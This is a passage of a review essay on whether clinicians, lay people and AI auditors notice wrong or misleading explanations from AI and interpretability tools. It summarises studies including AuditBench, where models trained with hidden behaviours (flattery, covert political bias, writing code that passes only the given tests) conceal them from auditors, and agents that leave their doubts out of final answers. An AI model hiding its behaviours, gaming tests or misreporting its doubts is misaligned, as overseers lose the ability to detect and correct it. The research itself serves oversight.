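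None of the eight versions made participants more accurate, but explanations consistently made them more confident in their decisions. The researchers warn of automation bias, and higher confidence without higher accuracy is a reason to worry about it. However, they planted no wrong explanations, so the study can't show how often analysts would have followed one. It does extend the earlier concern about confidence to professional case reviewers.

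Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP on a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The novices treated SHAP as the truth about the model and went back to its charts before answering questions. The experts were sceptical, skimmed the charts and often preferred their own code. Novices answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and experts 74.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small. Both groups were about equally confident, at roughly 6 out of 7.

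Some of the charts showed signs that the model had overfit to a few unusual passengers. Several experts took this as a reason to distrust SHAP, though the fault lay in the data and the model. Only two correctly distinguished the tool from the problem it displayed. In an audit, the others' distrust would have led them to discard sound evidence of a real problem.

Everyone in the study was between 21 and 30, and the researchers classed participants as experts mainly by a test of AI knowledge. In a first round of recruiting on public forums and LinkedIn, 400 people scored well on the test, but in interviews most turned out to know much less than their scores suggested and to be using generative AI for help. The 2020 survey predates today's chatbots, but it also recruited partly through social media and never interviewed its respondents.

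The survey's respondents mostly trusted the tool and blamed the model, while the experts in 2026 distrusted the tool and blamed it for the model's faults. Both results could arise because people blame whichever part they already trust less, whatever the evidence shows. Neither study can confirm this, because neither gave the same people a broken tool in some cases and a faulty model in others and asked them which was which.

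## Do lay users and clinicians notice wrong explanations?

The data scientists who saw scrambled charts were judging a whole model. A doctor who receives an AI's diagnosis with a heat map has the narrower job of diagnosing one patient. Experiments with clinicians and lay people therefore usually record participants' decisions, and whether anyone noticed a wrong explanation has to be inferred from those decisions.

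### Random heat maps on faces

For *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) paid 1,058 people on the crowdworking site Amazon Mechanical Turk to guess ages from photographs. Most also saw the prediction of a neural network that was about as good at the task as people. Some groups also saw a saliency map, with a short guide to reading it and a request to take it into account.

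The maps came in three kinds. Sound maps came from the network that made the predictions and mostly highlighted eyes, wrinkles and mouths. Spurious maps came from a second network, which the researchers had trained on photos whose backgrounds grew brighter with the person's age, and they often highlighted the wall as well as the face. The researchers made the random maps without a network, by putting blobs of colour around an arbitrary point near the edge of the photo. The predictions always came from the same good network, so the spurious and random maps were deliberately wrong explanations.

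| What participants saw | Mean error in years (95% interval) | Rating of the maps (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Photo only | 10.0 (9.4–10.5) | |
| Prediction | 8.4 (7.8–9.0) | |
| Prediction and sound map | 8.0 (7.5–8.5) | 5.37 |
| Prediction and spurious map | 8.5 (8.0–9.1) | 5.05 |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 (8.1–9.2) | 4.71 |

None of the differences between the three kinds of map was significant, but the intervals are too wide to support Chu and colleagues' conclusion that the quality of the explanations was unimportant. If the groups are treated as independent, the gap of 0.7 years between sound and random maps could be anything from about zero to 1.4 years, which is almost as much as the 1.6 years people gained from seeing the prediction. The experiment had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year, but it would probably have missed a difference of half a year.

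But results from two further groups make a real difference look less likely. The researchers suspected that people were forgiving bad maps because the instructions stated the network's accuracy, so they removed that statement for these groups. The mean error was then 8.2 years with spurious maps and 8.0 with random ones, the same as with sound maps.

Chu and colleagues also measured trust, as the distance between a person's guess and the network's prediction. Guesses were about half a year further from the prediction with random maps than with no map, but the interval runs from 0.3 years closer to 1.5 years further. The researchers interpreted this as showing that faulty explanations did not lower trust. But it isn't clear that trust should have fallen. Someone who realised that the map had nothing to do with the network would have been right to keep using the network's good predictions.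 This measure can't distinguish that person from someone who never looked at the map.

Some people's written comments show that they noticed the problem. One gave the prediction little weight because "it looked like the model was picking inaccurate locations". Another thought the AI had done badly at finding the face but that the ages sounded mostly correct, "so i sort of went with it". Both blamed the model for a fault in the map, as the data scientists had.

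The ratings are weak evidence either way, because one question covered both how easy the explanations were to understand and whether they seemed reasonable. A blob on a wall is easy to understand, so a score of 4.71 may reflect that more than whether people found it reasonable.

I would also expect a wrong map to do little harm on this task, because correct maps hardly helped. People who saw correct maps without a prediction were off by 9.7 years, compared with 10.0 for people who saw only the photo. Attributing the prediction to a cartoon robot named Pat gave the same error as adding a correct map. Ignoring the maps was sensible, and many people probably did, since they spent about six seconds on each photo.

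### A faithful map of a biased model

In December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a trial in the medical journal *JAMA* that tested whether clinicians notice that a model is biased when they review its logic. The US Food and Drug Administration had called on developers to make the logic of medical AI transparent so that clinicians could do this kind of review. In this trial, the heat maps were correct, but the model they explained was biased.

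In an online survey, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They diagnosed two patients unaided and six with an AI that scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100. The scores came from a standard model for three of the six patients and from a deliberately biased model for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the scores and 231 to see the scores alone. Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate* reports that a map appeared only when a score reached 50, and that 418 people finished all nine cases, including one in which a hypothetical colleague gave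 the correct answer.

One biased model gave patients over 80 a high score for pneumonia, and another gave patients with obesity a high score for heart failure. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the researchers trained the first model to predict age and then presented it as a predictor of pneumonia. Its heat maps therefore highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

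Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the AI added or took away.

| | Scores alone | Scores and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, with an interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The maps may therefore have undone more than half of the harm from the bias, or none of it. The maps were also associated with a 1.5-point gain for the standard model, which had no bias to catch, so less than one point of the improvement could come from clinicians recognising the bias. Clinicians also chose the right treatment less often when they saw the biased predictions. According to Live Science, they did so 55.1% of the time, with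 or without maps, compared with 70.3% without AI.

Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand what heat maps show in general, as well as what the particular map shows. Someone who takes the bright areas as a rough guide to where the disease is, rather than a record of what the model used, may see highlighted bones as imprecision in the map and keep the diagnosis. The trial included no radiologists, who look at X-rays all day, and answering a survey about written cases is very different from treating patients on a ward.

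This result often appears alongside the age-guessing one as evidence that people don't notice bad explanations, but the two experiments call for opposite responses.

| | Random map of a good model | Faithful map of a biased model |
|---|---|---|
| What is at fault | The tool | The model |
| Right response | Doubt the map, keep using the prediction | Believe the map, doubt the prediction |
| Result of ignoring the map | No harm | The bias goes unnoticed |

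In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, clinicians would have been right to defer to the tool. The trial measures whether clinicians can use a sound tool to catch a bad model, so it doesn't measure whether they would catch a broken tool.

You can't tell from a single odd map whether the model is behaving oddly or the map is wrong. If the collarbones are bright, the model could be using bone density, or the software could have attached another patient's map. A doctor can set the AI aside and diagnose the patient unaided, but an auditor has to find out which of these happened.

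### Labels as easier evidence than maps

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) reports a smaller study in which 54 people judged the model itself. They played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw dog photos with the model's predicted breeds and saliency maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. Some models were normal and others had a known defect. As in the clinical trial, the maps were real outputs of the model being rated.

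| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained with each breed on its own background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on partly wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

(The numbers are median ratings. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.)

Participants firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels. They also rejected a model whose top layer the researchers had randomised, and one that had to classify breeds it had never learned. They overwhelmingly cited the predicted breeds as their reason, and hardly ever the saliency maps. A participant who could recognise a pug could tell that the label "Great Pyrenees" was wrong without looking at the map.

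The model that had learned backgrounds is the most relevant to audits, because such a model can name the right breed for the wrong reason as long as each breed appears against its usual background. The map is then the main clue that the model is relying on the background. For every kind of map, most participants said it did not highlight the part of the image they had expected. Yet they were less decisive about rejecting this model than the others, and some still recommended it.

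According to the paper's abstract, people failed to identify defective models using the maps. That seems slightly harsh to me. With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, the median fell from 4 for the normal model to 2 for the one that relied on backgrounds, which suggests that many people did use the maps. Only integrated gradients showed no drop. That method multiplies by pixel values, so the dog's outline may have stayed visible and reassured people, though the study didn't test this. With 54 participants, I wouldn't draw strong conclusions from a difference between methods.

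Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may have relied on labels because dog breeds are familiar, and that it is unclear what they would do on a task they know nothing about. They might rely more on the maps, or simply accept the prediction.

### Four combinations of advice and explanation

In all these experiments, either the model or the map was wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested cases where the advice and the explanation could each be right or wrong. The 85 participants were medical students and doctors who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists.

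Each participant read 80 X-rays. For each one, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and it was right 70% of the time. The participant then rated the finding as definitely present, maybe present or not present. The advice came alone in 20 cases, with a saliency map in 20, with a short text in 20 and with both in 20. Participants believed they were working with four different AI models, but the same classifier produced all the advice. The text came from a language component trained on sentences from real radiology reports, so it sounded like a colleague's notes.

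The system made the errors itself; the researchers did not plant them. Three radiologists rated from 1 to 7 how much of each explanation was clinically correct, and the researchers picked cases that covered the whole range. "Correct" here means true of the patient, so a sentence that accurately describes a shadow on the lung counts as correct even if the classifier never used that shadow. The study therefore tests whether people catch false statements about an X-ray they can see, which should be easier than catching false statements about a model's internals.

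Splitting the explanations into a better and a worse half gives four combinations, which Kayser and colleagues name as follows.

| | Worse explanation | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice wrong** | Revealing | Misleading |
| **Advice right** | Confusing | Convincing |

In one revealing case, the AI's finding of a partly collapsed lung was wrong, and the poor explanation helped clinicians spot the mistake. In a misleading case, its finding of bleeding into the air sacs was also wrong, but the explanation was good enough to persuade people. In a confusing case, the finding of inhaled material in the lungs was correct, but the poor explanation dissuaded people from accepting it. In a convincing case, the finding of pneumonia was correct and the explanation was good.

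Averaged over everything, no kind of explanation made a significant difference to accuracy. The differences appear once the cases are separated.

When the advice was wrong, people who saw only text explanations were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than people who saw maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than people who saw both. In misleading cases, text made people 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than no explanation did. In confusing cases, however, text did better than maps by 6.6 points and better than the two together by 5.7 points.

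Saliency maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation when the quality of the explanation didn't match the quality of the advice (the misleading and confusing cases).

When the two did match (the revealing and convincing cases), combining text and maps worked best, beating text alone by 7.1 points and maps alone by 4.5. The paper gives the combination's gain over no explanation as 6.3 points in one passage and 4.3 in another.

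The researchers preregistered the study but made many comparisons. After correction for multiple comparisons, some of these effects are no longer statistically significant, but the benefit of combined explanations in matching cases remains significant.

People agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when it came with text and 63.8% of the time on average otherwise. This tendency to agree could explain both of the results for text, because it lowers accuracy when the advice is wrong and raises it when the advice is right. In a confusing case, a doctor who spots the false sentence but accepts the diagnosis because the X-ray supports it gets the same score as a doctor who believes every word. So the success of text in those cases isn't evidence that anyone noticed its errors.

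When shown maps, people seem to have treated a bad explanation as a sign of bad advice. That was reasonable, because this system's wrong advice usually came with worse explanations. But if the explanation tool fails while the model is right, a doctor who follows this rule will reject a correct diagnosis.

The participants' preferences would have been a poor guide to which explanations to use. On average, they ranked text highest and maps lowest, below no explanation at all, and they guessed that the "model" with maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text. They also spent no longer on cases with wrong explanations than on cases with right ones. If they had been stopping to check whatever looked odd, they would probably have taken longer on the cases with wrong explanations.

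### Planted errors since 2025

No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given clinicians sound advice with deliberately wrong explanations. The closest recent experiment with lay people is a navigation task in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), in which a digital assistant sometimes gave the opposite of the correct direction, along with an invalid explanation. The researchers warned participants about this at the start, so anyone who recognised a bad suggestion also knew which way to go.

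Some participants recognised the bad suggestion and followed it anyway, because they had already expected to go that way or hoped it would be right this time. They also did not always understand when or why an explanation was wrong. These participants noticed by the strict definition, but someone reading a log of their turns would see only deference. Because the direction and the explanation were wrong together, the experiment can't separate the effect of the bad explanation from that of the bad direction.

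A wrong explanation of a right decision seems harder to catch. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes earlier work in which most people shown a flawed explanation of a correct AI decision tried to make sense of the explanation rather than immediately doubting the decision. One of the data scientists did the same with a scrambled SHAP chart. People were more likely to question the AI when a picture and a text contradicted each other, but a wrong picture and a wrong text could reinforce each other.

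That work also found that misleading pictures often persuaded people more than errors in text did, whereas in the X-ray study, text misled people. I don't think either finding shows that pictures or text are more misleading in general. Both studies suggest that two explanations together give people something to compare, unless both explanations contain the same error.

Other recent studies gave people wrong advice but did not plant wrong explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that people followed wrong advice about equally often with no explanation as with any of the kinds tested, though they rated some kinds as more helpful than none. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) covers three studies. On one task, people recovered from the AI's errors least often when they saw explanations by a language model, although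 the differences were not significant. On another task, they recovered most often when they saw explanations.

### Why the results differ

The task determines what a person can check. In the dog study, people could see that the label was wrong without the maps. In the age study, people couldn't tell whether someone was 41 or 48, even with the maps. Chest X-rays fall between these, because a trained reader can check a sentence about the left lung against the image. An explanation can help people catch an error only if they read it and it points them to something they can verify. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that the researchers had assumed participants would read every explanation in detail, but the data showed that they hadn't. Later experiments have tried to make checking easier.

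*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites a favourable result from Senoner and colleagues, who found that experts with saliency maps were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. This is appropriate reliance, but the result concerns wrong predictions, not wrong maps. By contrast, the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions. Adding saliency maps raised it only to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. The review rated only eight of its studies as having a low risk of bias, so the evidence in medicine is weaker than the number of papers suggests.

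Expertise only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating for 79.7% of cases with correct suggestions and 19.8% with wrong ones. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions came without explanations, so these results show the effect of bad advice alone. An explanation that exposes the error has to counteract that effect, and the heat maps in the pneumonia trial had to do so for readers who weren't radiologists.

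Explanations also seem to affect novices more than experts. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites skin-disease experiments by Xu and colleagues in which explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. Both findings are consistent with novices putting more weight on whatever explanation they get, which would help them more when the explanation is good and hurt them more when it is bad.

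The form of an explanation changes how much people agree with the AI. The same paper on arousal diagnostics cites work by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists became more accurate and more receptive to the AI when the explanation pointed to features of the image than when it compared the image with typical examples. The radiologists were largely unaware of this effect, so asking them whether the explanation had influenced them would not have revealed it.

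Kayser and colleagues' participants followed wrong advice more often when it came with text, even though they could compare each sentence with the X-ray on the screen. This is the most worrying of these results for audits of language models, because activation explainers also produce fluent sentences, and an auditor has no such picture to compare them with.

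## Do AI auditors notice when internal evidence is wrong?

Researchers can run the same AI auditor hundreds of times while changing only its evidence. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, used this method to test what an auditor does with evidence that looks right but belongs to another case. The test resembles the earlier one that gave data scientists rearranged feature names.

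### Evidence from the wrong passage

The auditor was Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from 2024. It wrote reports on 60 passages from 11 laws and policy documents about AI, including the EU AI Act and China's rules for recommendation algorithms. For each passage, it had to identify who was obliged to do what, quote the supporting words and cite entries from a package of evidence. Yoo paired each passage with ten versions of the package and kept the instructions the same, which gave 600 reports.

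Several packages held internal evidence from an even smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, that had processed the same passage. An entry could give an SAE feature's label and the word that activated it most, the five tokens that the logit lens ranked highest at some layer, the effect of steering on the model's predictions, or a short guess in plain English at what the activations meant. The guesses came from the SAE labels and stood in for an activation explainer. In the shuffled control, the passage stayed the same but, without the auditor knowing, all the internal evidence came from a different passage.

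The auditor did have general warnings. Every entry carried a caveat, and the prompt described the entries as hypotheses or pointers and the passage as the primary source. The auditor was supposed to cite an entry only if it directly supported a finding, so it should have cited few, if any, of the shuffled entries.

The auditor cited an average of 9.65 entries per report when the evidence didn't match the passage, compared with 10.13 when it did. These averages may include repeat citations, because the paper's counts for each tool add up to only about half of 10.13. The SAE labels allow a closer comparison, since shuffling only moved the same labels to other passages. The auditor cited 93.2% of them (about 68 of 73) beside the right passage and 95.9% (about 70) beside the wrong one. Leaving a label out is at best a rough sign of doubt, but the auditor left out slightly fewer labels when they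 were beside the wrong passage, so nothing suggests that it could tell when they were misplaced.

With matching evidence, the auditor cited 33.9% of the logit lens entries but only 3.1% of the steering entries and 2.8% of the plain-English guesses. Yoo suggests hiding the labels in a future experiment to test whether readable ones, such as "transparency" and "accountability", invite too much trust. Readability can't be the whole explanation, because the guesses were also readable and the auditor rarely cited them. Each guess was explicitly marked as a stand-in, which may have made the auditor cautious when the other caveats did not.

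### Correct reports with irrelevant citations

Human reviewers summarised the issues in each passage before seeing any reports, then scored the reports from four of the ten conditions on a scale of 1 to 5. The table leaves out the condition that combined key sentences with internal evidence. Higher scores are better except for misuse, which measures how much a report over-reads internal evidence or relies on irrelevant entries.

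| Evidence in the package | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key sentences from the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence for this passage | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Internal evidence for another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Of the 60 shuffled reports, 39 scored at least 4 on both correctness and misuse. Only three of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak, and only one named an internal tool. A reviewer who checked only the conclusion could have approved, for example, a shuffled report on two articles of the Chinese rules. It correctly identified a duty of confidentiality in the text, but cited internal evidence about transparency from another passage.

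The count of 39 depends entirely on the correctness scores, because all 60 shuffled reports scored 5 for misuse. They were almost bound to, since any internal evidence they cited was the wrong evidence. Reviewers also agreed least on correctness. Two reviewers scoring the same report gave it the same correctness score only 48% of the time, though they were within one point 91% of the time. Since 20 of the shuffled reports scored 3 for correctness, stricter or more lenient reviewers could have changed the count a lot. The lack of warnings is stronger evidence than the count that the auditor hadn't noticed the swap.

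Reports with shuffled evidence also scored about one point lower on correctness than reports with matching evidence. One of them concerned an exception in the EU AI Act, under which some systems aren't classed as "high risk" unless they profile people. The auditor inferred a gap in risk assessment and missed part of the profiling rule. But reviewers didn't score any reports written from the passage alone, so it isn't clear how much of the difference arose because the wrong evidence misled the auditor and how much because it didn't help.

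The swap may also have been hard to spot. All 60 passages were about AI policy, and a label like "transparency" suits many of them. Yoo didn't test whether a careful reader could match the packages to their passages. Lek and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on activation explainers, measuring how much better another model's predictions were with the right description than with a mismatched one. If the right and wrong packages are nearly interchangeable, missing the swap reflects poor evidence as well as poor auditing.

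There is some reason to suspect this here, because even reports written with the matching internal evidence were less well grounded than those written with key sentences. Yoo also patched Gemma's activations to find where it processed two kinds of policy question. For one kind, patching the last token in layers 7 and 8 had a clear effect, but it disappeared when the prompt was reworded. For the other, no location passed the test. So the experiment gives little support for treating the many labels in the reports as causes of Gemma's behaviour.

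This was a workshop paper about one small auditor, and larger models might do much better. The auditor also had little need to check its evidence, because it could write a correct report from the passage alone. An auditor looking for a hidden fault in a model has no such text to rely on.

### False confessions in AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave an AI auditor that harder task. The researchers built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models rarely admit to these behaviours when asked.

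The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it listed ten guesses, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess described the behaviour. They ran the auditor 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 investigations per set.

The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone and 22.3% of the time with honesty steering. Honesty steering takes the difference between a model's activations on honest and dishonest answers and adds it to the model's activations while it replies. The auditor sees the normal and steered replies together. The steered replies often contained confessions to faults the model did not have. Nobody had planted these false confessions, but the auditor spent its effort following them up.

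Another steering tool showed its replies in the same way as the honesty tool but used a different direction, taken from answers that began with a confession. It did better than chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours and was among the best of the internal tools, so the honesty tool's format probably wasn't the problem.

A tool is worse than no tool if auditors succeed less often with it than with chat alone. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) reports a similar reversal outside auditing, where agents that benefited from sound tools did worse with persistently misleading ones than with no feedback.

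SAE features gave little benefit overall across the models, but they helped in at least one case. One model argued against regulating AI whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. The auditor identified this bias in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with SAE features. The features helped because they concerned AI governance and criticism of government, and the auditor kept asking about AI policy until the bias showed. An activation oracle raised the count to 14, and two tools that only varied the prompts raised it to 15.

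The auditor treated both the SAE features and the false confessions as leads to follow up by questioning the model. This questioning is some form of checking, so deference alone doesn't explain the drop to 22.3%. The auditor may have believed the confessions, or may have doubted them only after using most of its 25,000-token budget. The success rates don't distinguish between these explanations. They also don't measure how often the auditor would accuse a sound model, because all 56 models had something to find.

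### Why useful evidence often goes unused

Some tools in AuditBench produced relevant evidence without making the auditor more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Auditors often fail to use a good tool. One tool lets the auditor give a model raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format, which can elicit information that chatting with it would not. The auditor never called this tool in two thirds of the runs where it was available. When the researchers had another model write up to 100 such texts at a time, the success rate rose to 58.0%, the highest of any tool.

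Noisy tools also distract auditors from methods that would have worked. The false confessions are one example. Another is a tool that supplied summaries of 50 earlier conversations, chosen because an automated judge had found them bizarre or concerning. Auditors who read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as auditors with chat alone. Half of them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which auditors without the summaries almost never raised. Auditors with the summaries found excessive concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for auditors with chat alone. They more often detected a habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, which they found in 41 runs instead of 17.

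Even sound evidence on the right subject may not lead auditors to the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. Its SAE features included "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but auditors asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating. In another case, the summaries plainly described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and auditors mistook this for flattery.

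Auditors were misled only in the distraction case. In the other two cases the evidence was good, but they ignored it or didn't know what to do with it. This complicates any test with planted failures, because an auditor that never opens the tool can't be fooled by it and would appear properly sceptical. *How to train your model organism* (2026), a study of models with planted clinical biases, addresses part of this problem by scoring the relevant information in a tool's output separately from the quality of the auditor's investigation.

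### Calculators and search engines that fail silently

Few studies give AI auditors wrong internal evidence, but many more examine how language model agents respond when ordinary tools return wrong answers without an error message. In *Tools Fail* (2024), Sun, Min and colleagues gave five models a broken calculator. Asked for (2 + 3) × 5, it might return 21, 205 or −25. The models often copied the wrong number and invented a justification for it, and some did far worse than they had without a calculator.

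The same models could detect many of these errors when the researchers asked them only to accept or reject the calculator's output. GPT-3.5 answered 23% of the problems correctly with the broken calculator, but judged 79% of outputs correctly in the accept-or-reject test, where half the outputs were correct. A one-sentence warning that the tool could be wrong also raised GPT-3.5's accuracy with the broken calculator from 46% to 81% when it reasoned step by step. In the accept-or-reject test, however, warnings made the smaller models reject many correct outputs. An auditor may therefore miss errors that it would catch if asked to check for them.

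Newer models have the same weakness. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with three tools and replaced the relevant part of each result with a plausible error. For example, a search result might name a former German chancellor as the current one. The table shows how often the models repeated the error in their final answer, overall and on items they could get right without the tool.

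| Tool | Repeated the error | Repeated it despite being right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by another AI agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The last column is the better evidence of misplaced trust. All 14 models could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after seeing corrupted search results. Relying on a search engine is more reasonable when a model can't name the chancellor, for example. But models repeated even nonsensical errors, such as search results naming "11" as the chancellor, 12.6% of the time.

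Yang and colleagues also ran the search test on four stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, using a subset of the questions. The models repeated plausible errors about half the time, and did so on 33% to 40% of the questions they had answered correctly without searching. They are far more capable than the 2024 models, so general capability doesn't seem to be enough to solve the problem.

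Of the three, the summaries most resemble an activation explainer, since both describe in fluent English something the agent hasn't read. In a further test, agents answered questions about long documents using another agent's account of them, and repeated the account's false claims 94.7% of the time.

Models can also be more likely to repeat an error when they called the tool themselves. Six of the models repeated wrong numbers from code execution 40.2% of the time when they had called the tool, but only 1.8% of the time when a user supplied the same numbers. For search results and summaries, the difference was much smaller. A test that pastes a tool's output into the prompt may therefore underestimate how much an auditor would trust a tool it called itself.

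### Doubts that don't reach the report

The models in these experiments often had doubts that they left out of their final answers. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning of two Qwen models in runs where the models repeated an error from code execution. The models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of these runs, and wrote down the correct number in 73% and 64%. Yet across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated an error from search or code execution included a warning. Most of the models also called the code tool more often when its results were wrong, which suggests that they suspected a problem.

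In these runs, the auditor had doubts but its answer didn't reflect them, so they count as neither noticing nor simple deference. Yoo's experiment scored only finished reports, so it can't show whether its auditor had similar doubts. Instructions to verify conflicting results reduced the share of repeated errors by about 4 to 10 percentage points, depending on the tool, and hardly affected accuracy when the tools worked.

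Agents also correct some errors without mentioning them. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) found that models often quietly replaced a tool's output when they could recompute it themselves, and trusted it almost completely when they couldn't. An auditor can't recompute an SAE feature the way it can redo a multiplication. If the pattern carries over, AI auditors will trust interpretability tools most, though the study didn't test any of these tools.

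How a tool fails also affects whether agents admit the failure. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four agents in 2,100 runs with faulty tools. When a tool refused a request outright, agents tended to admit that they had failed. When it returned only part of the data, they confidently gave a wrong answer in up to 38% of runs.

Interpretability tools often return only part of what they find. AuditBench's SAE tool drops features that a language model judges to be only about syntax, and ignores positions in the text where the features don't form a coherent theme. This keeps the output manageable, but an auditor who sees nothing suspicious can't tell whether the model is clean or the filter removed the evidence. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) examines how the text an agent receives can misrepresent what a tool did, for example by not mentioning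 that a list was cut short. According to the paper's title, such text also misleads the agents' verifiers.

Automatic checks are a possible safeguard, but they work poorly on prose. The detector in *Outcome Monitors* (2026) caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values but only six of 27 in plausible text. A corrupted value spread to later steps in about one in five traceable runs, and around two thirds of those runs still passed the task. Someone who checked only the result would miss the corruption in these runs, just as they would miss irrelevant citations in a correct report.

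### Results with stronger auditors

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have repeated Yoo's shuffle with a leading model. The closest is *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which gave Claude Opus 4.8 real interpretability outputs and measured whether the outputs helped.

The auditor saw a conversation with another model and a proposed edit to the prompt, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the model's behaviour. In one example, the open model Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, claiming that a function returned values from 2 to 9 when the true range was 2 to 11. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. The researchers had already run each edit, so they knew the right answer without having to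 trust any explanation.

Opus 4.8 could make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE. None of the three tools improved its predictions compared with reading the conversation alone. The result was similar when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings.

The tools' outputs did change Opus's answers, sometimes for the better, as when they revealed an association that the model under study had memorised. But other outputs lacked the relevant information or misled Opus, and these cancelled out the gains. An auditor that could tell good outputs from bad ones should have kept at least some of the gains, so the result suggests that even a strong model struggles to tell them apart.

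Opus had little evidence to work with. The outputs usually included both the thing to be edited and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The autoencoder's descriptions included an explicit claim that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The researchers also didn't let Opus change the prompt or the activations, because it could then have run the edit and seen the answer. A real auditor could do that, so the experiment tests only whether an auditor can recognise a misleading output by reading it.

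In contrast, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that auditing agents did better with natural language autoencoders when investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such models get their behaviour from narrow extra training, and that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with them will also help with behaviour that arises naturally. Narrow training may leave unusually clear traces inside a model. If so, auditors could learn to trust a tool on models where it is nearly always right, then rely on it just as much on models where it is wrong more often.

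## What makes overseers more likely to notice?

A doctor can check a sentence about the left lung against the X-ray in seconds, but an auditor who doubts an SAE label may have to train another autoencoder to test it. Researchers have tried to help people catch more errors by making checks easier, forcing people to think before they see an AI's advice, adding evidence, and warning them. Most of these experiments used wrong advice from an AI rather than a wrong account of how a model works, so the results apply only partly to model audits.

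### Making checks cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people who follow wrong advice are often making a strategic choice. They can work on the problem, either alone or by checking the AI's explanation, or they can accept the answer with no effort. They choose whichever seems more worthwhile once they take the effort into account. The paper makes this argument in words, but a simple formula captures the main idea. If w is the share of wrong outputs, g the chance that a check exposes a wrong one, B the value of getting the answer right and C the cost of the check, then checking pays when

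wgB > C

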